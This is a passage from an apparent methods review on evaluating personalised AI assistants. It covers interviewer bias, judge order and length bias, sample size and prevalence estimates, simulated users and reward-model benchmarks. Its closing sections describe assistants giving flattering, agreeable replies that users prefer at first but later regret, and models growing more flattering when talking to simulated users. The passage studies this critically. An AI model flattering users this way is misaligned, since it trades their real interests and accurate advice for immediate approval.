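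People can strongly favour a product because of who is asking. In *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) showed 200 men in Bangalore the same video clip on two identical phones. The interviewer said that one phone used her new video player. Of the men, 103 thought the clip looked better on her phone, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference. Among those with a preference, 72% chose her phone, a larger share than the 62% in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*.

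In psychology, demand characteristics are cues that reveal to participants what a researcher hopes to find. Half of the participants were university students and half were rickshaw drivers. The bias was largest among drivers interviewed by a foreign researcher through a translator. They preferred her phone by 35 to 7. With a local interviewer, the drivers' margin was 19 to 9, but the difference between the interviewers was not statistically significant in this experiment.

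In a second experiment, Dell and colleagues made one clip visibly worse by cutting its resolution and halving its frame rate. When the interviewer did not connect herself with either clip, 4 of 50 drivers preferred the worse one. When the foreign interviewer said that the worse clip used her player, 27 of 50 preferred it. Among students, the number rose from 1 to 10. Some participants were probably being polite and may not have believed what they said, but a researcher who recorded only their answers could not have known.

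These interviews lasted two or three minutes and were with strangers, all of them men in one city, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other studies. The risk is still hard to dismiss in user case studies, because participants may spend hours with the people who built the system.

Expectations can also change users' experience, even if the users aren't trying to please anyone. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) describes an experiment in which players who expected a game to contain adaptive AI had a better experience, although the game did not adapt. In another experiment, people told that a word-puzzle system was adaptive expected to do better with it than people told that it was not.

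The evidence is mixed, though. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people who were told that a computer mouse had AI support expected to perform better, but the claim did not change their performance, perceived workload or usability ratings. Expectations may have more influence when users judge a personalised assistant, because they have no target to hit and no obvious measure of success, but neither paper tested this.

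Researchers could measure the effect by varying which model a user gets independently of whose model they say it is. Each user would try their own model and another user's, and each model would be described as the user's own in some trials and as someone else's in others. Comparing the trials by description would estimate e, and comparing them by actual model would estimate m. Because this deceives users, the researchers would have to explain the deception afterwards.

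Hiding the names of the models is simpler, but users can tell which model wrote a reply if it mentions their job or dog. Zhang and colleagues measured how much these mentions changed judges' ratings, and suggest that language models that often write them may also give higher ratings to replies that contain them. In a study with people, researchers could remove personal details from both replies, or ask users afterwards to guess which model was theirs. If users guess no better than chance, the blinding probably worked.

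### Order and length

The order of two outputs can affect a judge's verdict even when there is little bias on average. Hong and colleagues found that their judge only slightly favoured one position overall, but that reversing the order changed 9.3% of its verdicts. They therefore ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the two results. Human judges may remember a pair they have just seen, so randomising the order in each trial is more practical for them.

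An unbalanced order distorts a swap test most when each user's own model always comes first, because any preference for the first position then adds to m in the same way as e. If model 1 always came first for both users, the effect of this preference would cancel out, just as a difference in general quality does.

A less obvious problem is that personalisation may appear to succeed or fail only because it changes the length of replies. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites evidence that automatic judges and preference models favour longer replies. Among the seven assistants that Hong and colleagues tested, the more an assistant shortened its replies when given a user profile, the less the judge favoured them, with a correlation of 0.96. The only assistant that did not systematically shorten its replies was also the only one whose personalised replies won in all five groups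 of users. With just seven assistants, this does not prove that length was the cause, but some of the apparent failures of personalisation may have been due to shorter replies.

A swap test cancels out a liking for longer replies that everyone shares, but not differences in how much length people want. Those differences should count because they are real differences in preference, but they may be all the system has learned. To check this, Shen and colleagues looked again at two simulated users in the story task, a children's librarian and the editor of a literary magazine, keeping only pairs of stories whose lengths differed by no more than 10%. The librarian's model won 54 of 55 decided comparisons when the librarian judged and 5 of 49 when the editor did. When they also required the stories to be about equally easy to read, it won 33 of 33 with the librarian judging and 3 of 34 with the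 editor. The system had therefore learned something about these two personas besides length and reading level, at least for the small share of the 500 story prompts that produced such pairs.

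## How far do findings from a few people reach?

A user case study of six people can show convincingly that a system learned what those six want. How well that finding applies to other people depends on where the researcher recruited the participants.

### Who takes part

A convenience sample consists of whoever is easy to recruit, such as colleagues or people who answer an advertisement. The main danger is that their reasons for taking part may be related to the result. Volunteers for a study of AI assistants probably use them more, and give them more feedback, than most people do. That would make them similar to the expressive users in *UXBench Pro*, for whom personalised replies won.

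In a random sample, chance alone decides who takes part. This removes the bias, provided that few people refuse, but a small random sample can still miss whole groups. If a proportion π of the population has a certain kind of preference, a random sample of n people includes at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − π)ⁿ.

| Share of the population with the preference | Chance that six people include at least one | People needed for a 95% chance |
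|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 5 |
| 30% | 88% | 9 |
| 10% | 47% | 29 |
| 5% | 26% | 59 |
| 1% | 6% | 299 |

A sample of six is slightly more likely to miss a preference held by one person in ten than to include it. If the sample includes one such person, the researcher may not realise that others share the preference, since anyone can be unusual in their own way. The chance that a sample of six includes at least two such people is only 11%.

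Recruiting people of different ages or nationalities often does little to widen the range of preferences in a small sample. Suppose that 20% of younger users and 40% of older users want detailed answers, and that the two age groups are equally large. A random sample of six has an 11.8% chance of including nobody who wants detailed answers. Recruiting exactly three younger and three older users reduces this only to 11.1%, because most of the variation is between people in the same age group, even though older users are twice as likely to want detail. If age had nothing to do with the preference, balancing the sample by age would not help.

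The alternative is to ask people what they want and choose those whose answers differ. This works much better for finding out whether a system can handle a range of preferences, but it cannot show how common each preference is, because the researcher decided how many people with each preference to include.

*RobotEQ 3.0* chose the people with the most extreme answers, which can also exaggerate how much users differ. Some of those answers will be extreme by chance. If half the variance in a questionnaire's scores comes from inconsistent answering, people who score two standard deviations above the mean will average only about one above it on a retest. Researchers should therefore describe the chosen users by fresh answers rather than the ones used to select them.

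Screening can show how common each kind of user is if the researcher screens a random sample and keeps a record of everyone in it. Suppose 200 randomly chosen people fill in a questionnaire, and 20 of them want replies that give their sources. The researcher then picks ten people who want sources and ten who don't, at random within each group. The system suits five of the ten who want sources and nine of the ten who don't. That is 70% of the people studied, but weighting each group by its share of the random sample gives a population estimate of 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 90% = 86%.

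### How many judgements each person makes

Good sampling is wasted if the researcher can't tell whether the system worked for each person. Suppose a user prefers their personalised model to the alternative in 67% of comparisons, about the rate at which volunteers preferred PReF's personalised replies. The number of choices needed to detect this with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result, is approximately

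n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(0.67 × 0.33)) / (0.67 − 0.5)]² ≈ 51.

The 1.645 comes from a one-sided 5% test and the 0.842 from 80% power. The formula uses a normal approximation, and an exact test needs a few more choices. With only ten choices, the personalised model would have to win at least nine to reach significance, and it would do so 11% of the time.

Asking a user to make 50 choices is reasonable for some kinds of output. At the pace Peng and colleagues estimated, comparing 50 pairs of phone screens would take 12 to 19 minutes. Comparing 50 pairs of long essays could take days, and the user might get tired or change their mind before finishing.

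The choices also need to cover the situations in which the person would use the system. Normand (2016) argues in *Less Is More* that, for judging whether an experiment worked, a representative sample of each person's performances matters more than a representative sample of people. Fifty judgements about recipes, all made on one afternoon, may be of little use for predicting what the same person wants from an email next week.

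When the total number of judgements is fixed, collecting more from each person means studying fewer people. Suppose that users' true win rates for a personalised model average 60%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and that the researcher can collect 300 judgements. The table gives the standard error of the estimated average and of the estimate for a single user whose true rate is 60%.

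| Design | Error in the average win rate | Error in one user's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 people, 50 judgements each | 9 points | 7 points |
| 30 people, 10 judgements each | 4 points | 15 points |
| 300 people, 1 judgement each | 3 points | 49 points |

Asking 300 people once gives the best estimate of the average, in line with the bound Barreto and colleagues derived. But it reveals almost nothing about any one person, so the researcher could not tell whether the system suits everyone moderately well or suits most people and fails the rest.

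### Estimating how many people benefit

The prevalence of an effect is the proportion of a population that shows it. Suppose that six randomly chosen users all benefit from a system, and that each user's result is correct. If a proportion γ of the population benefits, the probability of six successes out of six is γ⁶. Setting this to 0.05 gives γ = 0.61, the one-sided 95% lower bound on prevalence. Six successes out of six are therefore compatible with a system that gives no benefit to almost 40% of the population.

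The same reasoning puts an upper bound on the failure rate. With no failures among 12 users, the 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/12) = 22%. Getting it below 10% takes 29 users without a failure, and 5% takes 59. These numbers match the first table because both calculations find how many people a researcher needs to be 95% sure of including at least one of a given type.

One failure matters a lot in a group this small. If a system benefited exactly half the population, at least five of six randomly chosen users would benefit 11% of the time. Five successes out of six therefore do not show, at the usual 5% level, that a system benefits a majority.

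Individual results are rarely certain, though. Some people will pass a test by luck. Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, allow for this with a simple model. Let α be the probability that someone passes even though the effect is absent in them. A randomly chosen person then passes with probability

θ = γ + (1 − γ)α.

If k of n people pass, we can replace θ with k/n and solve for γ:

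γ = (k/n − α)/(1 − α).

This is also the most probable value of γ given the data, if every value was equally likely beforehand and k/n is at least α.

In the LineCoSpar study, the predicted best gait won all four hidden comparisons for four of the six people. If a perfect score counts as a pass and each comparison is a coin toss when the method has learned nothing, α is 1/16. The estimated prevalence is then (4/6 − 1/16)/(1 − 1/16) = 0.64, with a 96% interval from about 0.25 to 0.92. But a wearer with firm preferences would give a random gait a perfect score with probability 1/5. Using α = 1/5 lowers the estimate to 0.58, with an interval from about 0.13 to 0.90. Under either assumption, the method might work for most people or for a small minority.

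Ince and colleagues specify that γ is the proportion of people who would pass this particular test because of a real effect, which can be much lower than the proportion who have the effect. Suppose the method worked for everyone, and each person's predicted best gait would win 80% of its comparisons. Each person would then have only a 41% chance of winning four out of four, and the estimated prevalence would be about 0.37 even in a very large study.

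More judgements per person reduce this problem but don't remove it. Suppose six users each make about 50 choices and prefer their own model 67% of the time. Each has an 80% chance of a significant result, but all six will get one only about a quarter of the time. In simulations by Ince and colleagues, the average estimate of prevalence depended mostly on the number of trials per person, while adding people mainly made the estimate less variable.

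Small studies also need a higher success rate to support the same conclusion. In *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science*, Ince, Kay and Schyns (2022) test each person at the 5% level. They report that 4 passes out of 5, 6 out of 10, 10 out of 20 and 22 out of 50 can each support a lower bound of 0.25 on prevalence. The best estimate of prevalence falls from 0.79 in the smallest study to 0.41 in the largest.

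All of these bounds and intervals assume random sampling from the population of interest. If a researcher picks three users who want brief answers and three who want detail, and the system suits all six, the 0.61 bound does not apply to the public. At best, it applies to the people the same procedure would recruit, and that population is hard to describe. Increasing the sample size doesn't solve this, because even 500 volunteers are not a random sample of the public.

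### The dispute over small samples

Psychologists have argued about how many people an experiment needs, especially since a large project failed to reproduce about two-thirds of the published findings it tested. Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, defend the small-N design, in which a few people each complete many trials. They regard each person as a separate replication, so a study that finds the same pattern in six people has already repeated its result five times.

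Their main objection to large studies is that averaging can hide an effect that only some people show. They simulated four participants, each with 400 response times in each of four conditions, and tested for an interaction between two experimental factors. When a participant had the interaction, testing that participant alone detected it more than 90% of the time. Averaging the four participants detected it nearly 100% of the time when all of them had it, but only about 30% of the time when even one did not.

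An average can hide an effect that helps some people and harms others. In a simulation by Ince and colleagues, the effect varied between people but averaged zero across the population. With 500 trials per person, 32 of 50 people had individually significant effects, although a test of the group average correctly found no effect. A preference-learning system that pleased half its users and annoyed the other half would produce the same pattern. A researcher estimating how many people benefit would therefore need one-sided tests to avoid counting annoyed users as successes.

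In *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, Brysbaert (2019) argues for larger samples. Brysbaert considers an average difference of 0.4 standard deviations between two conditions a good first estimate of the smallest effect worth studying in psychology. To detect a difference of that size with 80% power, an experiment in which everyone tries both conditions needs 52 people. With ten people, the power is 24%.

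Low power also makes statistically significant effects look larger than they are. With 20 people, a difference has to exceed about 0.47 standard deviations to be significant. If journals publish only significant results, every published study of that size will report a difference at least that large, even if the true difference is smaller. Brysbaert also shows how widely small studies can disagree. Studies with about 20 participants that compared the vocabularies of older and younger adults produced estimates ranging from 1.5 standard deviations in favour of the young to 2.5 in favour of the old.

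Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides are trying to find out different things. Brysbaert asks for 52 people in order to detect an average difference. Smith and Little want to know whether an effect occurs in a given person, and then whether it occurs in the next. Brysbaert accepts that taking several observations from each person increases power. Smith and Little recommend larger samples when the goal is to estimate a property of a population, when observing people changes what is being studied, or when each person can supply only a little data.

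All three conditions can apply to preference-learning systems. The claim that a system will suit other kinds of people is about a population. People often work out what they prefer while answering, so asking can change the preference. And few users will make hundreds of choices.

Differences between users are another reason for caution in applying the small-N argument to preferences. Smith and Little's best example is vision science, where papers often report on two or three observers and the findings have held up well. They quote the vision scientist John Ross, who says small samples work there partly because observers differ so little when measured carefully. Developers build personalised systems because they expect users to differ, so the same result in three users is weaker evidence about a fourth than it would be in vision science.

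The argument better supports a claim about the learning method. Correctly adapting to six people who want very different things is decent evidence that a method can follow preferences in several directions. A product team deciding whether to give the system to a million people has a different problem. Normand prefers studying individuals but accepts that group experiments suit what he calls "engineering problems", such as predicting the effect of a large-scale treatment. He sees these as the last stage of research, after individual studies have established what makes the treatment work.

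Prevalence estimates connect the two approaches, but their value with five or six people is easy to overstate. If nobody in the population had an effect, the probability that at least three of five people would pass a test at the 5% level would be 0.0012. (The 2021 paper by Ince and colleagues gives 0.0012 for two of five, but the probability of at least two is 0.023.) Three passes out of five are therefore strong evidence that somebody has the effect. The best estimate of its prevalence is 58%, but five people are far too few to make that estimate precise.

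### Varied outcomes and varied responses

Users can get different results from a system even if it suits them all equally well. The statistician Stephen Senn has long made this argument about medicine. *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine* (Senn, 2018) gives an example in which 50% of people with a headache are pain-free two hours after taking a placebo, as are 60% of those who take paracetamol. The 60% could be the same people every time, or everyone could get relief on 60% of occasions, so the figures don't show that paracetamol works for a particular 10% of people. Senn (2019) adds that the drug might shorten every headache by about a quarter, which would bring just enough of them under the two-hour limit to produce the observed difference.

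A preference study in which each user makes one comparison has the same problem. Suppose 60% of users choose the personalised reply over the generic one. Researchers may look for what distinguishes these users from the other 40%, although the two groups may not differ. Asking everyone to make a second comparison would help, as the table shows.

| Chose the personalised reply | If 60% of users always choose it and 40% never do | If every user chooses it 60% of the time |
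|---|---|---|
| Both times | 60% | 36% |
| Once | 0% | 48% |
| Neither time | 40% | 16% |

Senn describes a trial in which 71 patients received two doses of a drug. Twenty responded to both doses, 29 to neither, 14 only to the higher dose and eight only to the lower one. The last group is surprising, because a patient who benefits from a low dose should normally benefit from a higher one. Senn concludes that whether a patient "responded" probably varied from one occasion to the next.

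Chance does not explain everything in this trial, however. If the two outcomes had been unrelated, we would expect about 13 patients to respond to both doses and about 15 to respond only to the lower one. The patients were more consistent than that, so they must have differed in some lasting way. We can't tell from the counts alone whether the drug worked better for some patients or whether some were more likely to improve without it.

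Araujo, Julious and Senn (2016), in *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials*, set out how to separate these possibilities. An n-of-1 trial is the medical version of a single-case experiment. For a preference-learning system, let d_ij be the difference between user i's ratings of the personalised and generic models in their j-th comparison. We can write it as

d_ij = δ + τ_i + ε_ij,

where δ is the average benefit of personalisation, τ_i is how far user i's own benefit departs from that average, and ε_ij is variation from one comparison to the next. As in the swap test, the user's general tendency to give high or low scores cancels out.

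If each user makes only one comparison, the researcher sees only the sum of τ_i and ε_i1 and cannot separate them. With n users and k comparisons each, there are n(k − 1) degrees of freedom for estimating ε. That is zero when k = 1, and 24 when 12 users each make three comparisons. If the users' averages differ by more than variation in ε can explain, the users benefit to different degrees.

The model also suggests how to estimate one user's benefit from limited data. As Araujo and colleagues explain, a weighted average of the user's own result and everyone else's can be more accurate than either alone. In this model, the weight on the user's own average is

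σ_τ² / (σ_τ² + σ_ε²/k),

where σ_τ² and σ_ε² are the variances of τ and ε. If these are equal, the user's own data get a weight of 0.5 after one comparison and 0.75 after three. This is sensible when the users are a random sample. It can go badly wrong in a study of two users chosen for their opposite tastes, because it pulls both estimates towards an average that may describe nobody.

Researchers who have only one result per person sometimes compare how much the results vary with and without treatment. *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* shows why the untreated group is needed. In its simulated trial of 30 patients, someone who looked only at those taking the drug could easily call the most improved ones responders, but results also varied among the patients on placebo. A treatment that helps some people much more than others should usually make outcomes more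 varied. *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?* reports that in most of the trials it reviewed, outcomes varied about as much with treatment as without it, or less. It concludes that there may be less scope for tailoring treatments than people commonly assume.

This comparison could be seriously misleading for personalised systems, because successful personalisation can make people's satisfaction more equal. In the 70/30 population described at the beginning, setting the length for each person instead of always being brief would remove all variation in satisfaction, even though only the 30% would benefit, and they would benefit greatly. Repeated comparisons by the same users would reveal this uneven benefit, because the same people would benefit each time.

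### What one counterexample can refute

A single user can refute a claim about everyone. If a developer says a system fits any user after 30 comparisons, one person whom it clearly fails disproves the claim, however that person was recruited. The same person would not refute a claim that the system fits most users. Similarly, one success can show that the system can learn a certain kind of preference, but not that it is likely to.

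The failure has to be well established, however. A non-significant result may only mean that the user made too few choices. In the exoskeleton study, User 4's predicted best gait lost three of its four comparisons, which is a reason to investigate further but not a counterexample. If a user preferred a generic model to their personalised one in 35 of 50 comparisons, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation, since coin tosses would produce a result at least that bad only 0.3% of the time.

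Testing more people raises the chance of finding a false counterexample. If a researcher tests six users for harm at the 5% level, and the system makes no difference to any of them, there is a 26% chance that at least one will appear to be worse off. The simplest remedy is to test the apparent failure again with new comparisons. The researcher should also check that the user answers consistently and that the developer's claim was meant to cover people like them. For example, if a system was designed for English speakers, poor results for someone who writes to it in Finnish do not refute the claim.

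Smith and Little give an example from research on how people detect faint signals. In the 1970s, researchers used several mathematical models to explain how people decide when to report a signal. One aim was to account for "probability matching", in which people report signals about as often as they occur. In 1980, Dusoir tested 12 people individually. Some matched the true frequency, while others reported signals too often or too rarely, and none of the models could describe all 12. This was enough to show that each model failed as a general account, although 12 people were too few to establish how common each pattern was. Work on these models paused, and researchers later developed better ones that described how each decision depends on the ones before it.

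## Can simulated users stand in for real ones?

Recruiting enough people is hard, so researchers often test preference-learning systems on simulated users, which are language models instructed to answer as a particular person would.

The instructions may contain only demographic details such as age, job and country. Some researchers add preferences the person has written down, or examples of their past choices. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, including an evaluator's past judgements and stated reasons made predictions up to 9.9 percentage points more accurate than those of a judge with no personal data. The person described can also be fictional. Shenfeld and colleagues invented their 84 simulated users by giving each one two traits. A researcher can create thousands of varied users this way at little cost, and can check whether a system recovers the preferences assigned to them.

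### PRISM-X with simulated participants

Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with the language model GPT-4o playing each participant. It received the participant's demographics and their written descriptions of their values and how an AI should behave. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's conversations with the four models and ranked them. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models and ranked those. The comparison covers 1,855 trials by 497 people.

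On average, the simulated users liked the same models as the real ones. Kirk and colleagues estimated each model's overall strength from the human rankings and from the simulated ones, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.99 when GPT-4o read the participants' conversations and 0.98 when it held its own conversations. But each correlation is based on only four models, and it can be high even if two closely matched models are in the wrong order. The simulated users that read the participants' conversations ranked the pooled model above the personalised one, while the real users ranked the personalised model slightly higher. This comparison bears on whether individual data help.

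To measure accuracy for individuals, Kirk and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair of items at a time. Four models form six pairs. If C pairs are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs are in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D)/6.

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 on average for random rankings. Suppose a participant ranks four models in the order personalised, pooled, generic, prompted, and the simulated user ranks them pooled, personalised, prompted, generic. The two rankings agree on four of the six pairs of models and disagree on two (personalised and pooled, generic and prompted), so τ = (4 − 2)/6 ≈ 0.33.

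| Prediction of a participant's ranking | Mean tau | Favourite model identified |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0 | 25% |
| Simulated user, after its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| The average human ranking, for everyone | about 0.18 | about 31% |
| Simulated user, shown the participant's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |

The third row is calculated from Kirk and colleagues' estimates of how often people preferred each model to each of the others. Giving everyone the same ranking would have predicted individuals' rankings better than the simulated users that held their own conversations did, and almost as well as those that read the participants' conversations. This baseline has the advantage of using the human results, but it contains no information about any individual.

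The 0.57 is the agreement between participants' rankings and their ratings of the same conversations in the same trial, so it is not a retest. People would probably agree with themselves less after a few days. The 68% agreement in the three-day retest described earlier corresponds to a tau of only 0.36. The 0.57 is also too demanding a standard for simulated users that held their own conversations, because a real participant who talked to the four models again might rank them differently too. Kirk and colleagues had no repeat conversations to compare with.

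Even so, the simulated users behaved differently from the people they represented. They tended to raise familiar policy questions such as universal basic income and remote work. Only real participants discussed abortion, Israel and Palestine, or events after GPT-4o's training data ended. The simulated users' conversations were also much more alike than the real ones, especially on emotional wellbeing, where the real conversations varied most.

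The order in which models were listed affected simulated users far more than real ones. After holding their own conversations, simulated users ranked the model listed first as the best in 44.9% of trials and the model listed last in 7.2%. People ranked the model in each of the four positions as the best between 23.2% and 28.6% of the time. Kirk and colleagues randomised the order, so this bias mostly cancelled out in the averages, but it still made individual rankings less accurate. This partly explains how the simulation could get the averages right and the individuals wrong.

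The simulated users also wrote less naturally than people and flattered the models more, and the models became more opinionated and flattering than they were with people. A developer could therefore be testing behaviour that real users would rarely encounter. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a comparison of 31 simulators with 451 people in which many simulators were so polite and forgiving that they put the tested system in "easy mode".

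GPT-4o is an old model, and Kirk and colleagues note that better simulators exist. Better prompts alone may not be enough, however. In *AutoSim* (2026), simulated users of a search assistant averaged 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Changing the prompt altered such averages, but a classifier could still easily tell the simulated sessions from real ones. Training a model to simulate users seems more promising. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that its trained simulator scored 46.2% on a measure of valid conversations, compared with 14.1% for the best simulator released earlier, but that a large gap to real conversations remains.

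### Right on average, wrong about individuals

Suppose a researcher simulates 100 people from the earlier population, in which 70% want brief answers and 30% want detailed ones. If 70 of the simulated users want brief answers, the simulation matches the population average, but it may still give some individuals the wrong preference.

| Simulated users | Share who want brief answers | Individuals simulated correctly |
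|---|---|---|
| Each matches the real person | 70% | 100% |
| The same answers, shuffled among people | 70% | 58% on average |
| All 30 people who want detail simulated as wanting brief answers | 70% | 40% |
| Everyone simulated as wanting brief answers | 100% | 70% |

Simulated users can therefore match the correct average while individual accuracy is anywhere from 40% to 100%. High individual accuracy can also be misleading. If every simulated user wants brief answers, the simulation is right for 70% of people, which is more than the shuffled answers achieve, but it doesn't distinguish between any of them.

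Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, found a similar pattern in four survey datasets. They split each answer into the question's average answer and the person's deviation from it. Simulated answers tracked the averages reasonably well, but their squared correlation with people's deviations was only 2% to 11%. In all four datasets, the average of other people's answers predicted an individual's answer better than the simulation did, by 1 to 3 points out of 100. They also reviewed 52 papers that had applied simulated answers, and only six had compared the predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions.

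Some of each deviation is noise that nobody could predict. In one dataset, people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variance in their deviations was stable. The simulation captured about 5% of the variance, or less than a tenth of what was predictable.

Most of the stable part was specific to the question. A person may want short emails but long recipes, and a general description is unlikely to mention this. In another dataset, the squared correlation with people's deviations was 0.1% with no description, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with a full record of the person's earlier surveys. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 0.748 with full descriptions and 0.746 with demographics alone, compared with 0.629 for random answers. The paper suggests that simulations may rely mostly on demographic stereotypes.

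Making the simulated people more varied did not make them more accurate. In the dataset with descriptions of increasing detail, further training on human answers increased the spread of simulated answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the simulation captured even less of how each person answered particular questions.

This is a serious problem for claims about dissimilar users, because researchers usually choose them for how they differ from the average. A system that adapts correctly to two simulated users with opposite tastes may still not suit the real people they represent.

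Agreement between several simulators wouldn't prove that they represent real users accurately. *Wrong Together* (2026) points out that they may agree because they share an error. Comparing groups can cancel part of such an error. For instance, if a simulator overstates everyone's liking for detail by the same amount, it can still show correctly which group likes detail more.

People in these surveys did not choose between a system's outputs, and simulated users may match real ones better when their descriptions bear directly on the choice. Ahn and colleagues found that the simulation captured much more of people's individual views on ten policy questions than on the other questions in the same dataset. Similarly, someone's description of their preferred writing style might predict which of two drafts they would choose.

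### Automated judges of personalised replies

Developers also use reward models and language models to judge replies without simulating a user. Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models to predict human ratings of personalised replies, but the predictions had a Spearman correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings. Spearman correlation, like tau, compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1. The best language model judge reached about 0.37.

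The three human raters' scores had a correlation of only 0.325 with one another, so a correlation of 0.3 is less bad than it looks. But averaging the ratings removes some of this noise, so a good predictor should agree with the average more closely than the raters agree with each other. The raters also weren't the users whose conversations supplied the personal details, so even a perfect prediction of their ratings would not show what those users wanted.

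Zhang and colleagues also asked people and language models which facts about a user should influence a reply. People marked around 20% of the facts as relevant, and the models marked 40% to 60%. The models agreed more with one another than with people. Average kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was 0.60 among models, 0.43 among people, and 0.30 between models and people. Models can share errors like this, so agreement between simulators is unreliable.

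*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise the better reply for a particular user. Each of its 2,830 questions comes with a list of points that an answer for that user should cover. For each question, a language model wrote one reply that covered these points and another that avoided them. The reward models' highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas was 75.94%.

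The reward models in this test received no information about the user, so their success cannot show that they had learned individual preferences. Ma and colleagues attribute their success to overlap between what particular users want and what people want in general. The replies that covered the user's points also scored somewhat higher for general quality, averaging about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.3 to 4.6 for the others.

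Ma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model's score on the benchmark predicts how useful it is in practice. They used six reward models to improve a small language model's replies, first by picking the best of 16 replies and then by further training. The Spearman correlation between benchmark ranking and final performance was 0.26 for picking replies and 0.37 for training. For two earlier benchmarks, the correlation was at most 0.14.

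With only six models, this is very weak evidence. If the rankings were unrelated, a correlation of at least 0.26 would occur by chance about a third of the time, and one of at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. Each reward model's accuracy is fairly precise because it comes from hundreds of examples, but the ranking still includes only six models. A language model also judged the final replies against the same lists of points, so even a strong correlation would have shown only that the benchmark predicts whether replies cover those points, not whether users prefer the replies.

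### What simulated users are good for

Simulated users are useful for finding bugs. *Back in Style* (2026) notes that they can test a system in complete conversations, including its use of other software, and reveal faults that tests of single replies would miss. A developer doesn't need a realistic user to discover that the system saves one person's preferences under another person's name.

Simulated users can also show whether a method recovers known preferences. The researcher can compare the inferred preferences with the assigned ones, which isn't possible with real people because only their choices are visible. Users that follow a formula, like the 500 in Barreto and colleagues' experiment, are better for this than a language model, which may not follow its instructions consistently. If a method fails on users with simple, stable preferences, it probably won't work on people. A method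 that succeeds still has to cope with people's inconsistency, which the researcher can approximate by adding errors to the simulated choices at the rate found in a retest.

Simulation can help researchers plan a study with real people, but it can also mislead them. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) tested whether a system could learn a writing style from users' edits to its summaries. With simulated users, two learning methods beat the non-personalised system after one article and then stopped improving. They therefore cut the human experiment from 20 articles to 10 and from four target audiences to two.

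The results with people were different. Only one of the two methods improved significantly between the first article and the last, in a group of eight people who seemed mostly to delete sentences. Simulated users' edited summaries for children were almost twice as long as people's. Only 30 of the 76 people recruited remained in the analysis, because some had dropped out, 18 had finished implausibly fast and 16 had left the first summary unchanged. Planning the study from simulated users alone would have led to recruiting far too few people.

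Overly agreeable simulated users can also lead researchers to plan too small a study. If simulated users prefer the personalised model in 80% of comparisons, the formula in the previous section gives about 15 comparisons per user for 80% power. But if a real user prefers it in only 65%, the study needs about 67 comparisons for that user, and with 15 it would have only a 17% chance of a significant result. Researchers should therefore plan for a range of win rates.

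Simulated users may be most useful in a user case study for suggesting whom to recruit. A researcher could simulate thousands of users with different combinations of preferences and look for those the system serves badly. If it often fails those who want short answers with full sources, the researcher can recruit several real people with that preference and test the system on them. The simulation can't show how common such people are. It also can't rule out failures that didn't appear in it, because simulated users tend to be too similar to one another, and *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* reports that they represent some demographic and dialect groups less faithfully than others.

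## Does liking the output mean that the user is well served?

Even a real user who answers consistently may prefer a model that serves them badly. People usually compare two replies within minutes of reading them, but a reply's effects on their work, money or friendships may take weeks to appear.

### Four things a study can measure

Suppose a woman quarrels with her sister and asks an assistant for advice. She prefers a reply that takes her side over one that asks how her sister might see things. A week later, she wishes the assistant had challenged her, but she still talks to it about the quarrel most evenings. Meanwhile, the sisters have stopped speaking, though both would be happier if they made up.

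| Measure | What it records | Verdict on the agreeable assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate preference | Her choice or rating just after reading | Favourable |
| Endorsement on reflection | Whether she still approves once she has had time and learned more | Unfavourable |
| Behaviour over time | Whether she comes back and what she does with the advice | Favourable, if returning counts as approval |
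| Her interests | What is good for her, whether or not she notices | Unfavourable |

Interests are the hardest to measure because people disagree about what they are. On one view, a person's interests are whatever they would want if they were fully informed. On another, friendship and health are good for people regardless of what they want. A study can avoid this dispute by measuring outcomes that count as bad on almost any view, such as losing money by following false advice.

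*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares people's immediate and later ratings of a chatbot's answers. Eight participants installed a browser extension that asked them to rate answers straight away, and again when they received an email on a related subject. Over two weeks, they rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. They changed their trust rating for 40 of the conversations, lowering it for 32. One participant relied on ChatGPT when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned from one of them that the policy was no longer in force.

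Her case shows that a user can approve of an answer, act on it and later regret trusting it. The evidence for a general fall in trust is weaker. The p-value was 0.045, and trust was the only one of five tested qualities to meet the usual 0.05 threshold. If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, at least one would meet it by chance about 23% of the time. The second questionnaire also asked people whether they would now rate the answer differently, which may have encouraged them to do so.

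### What people rewarded in PRISM-X

Preference tuning can amplify qualities that people choose but that may not be good for them. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues had a language model score the replies from 1 to 10 on four traits: sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery), relationship-seeking (acting as a friend rather than a tool), specificity (concrete, tailored content), and opinionatedness (taking clear positions). They estimated how each trait related to participants' ratings on the 100-point scale, holding the other traits and reply length constant.

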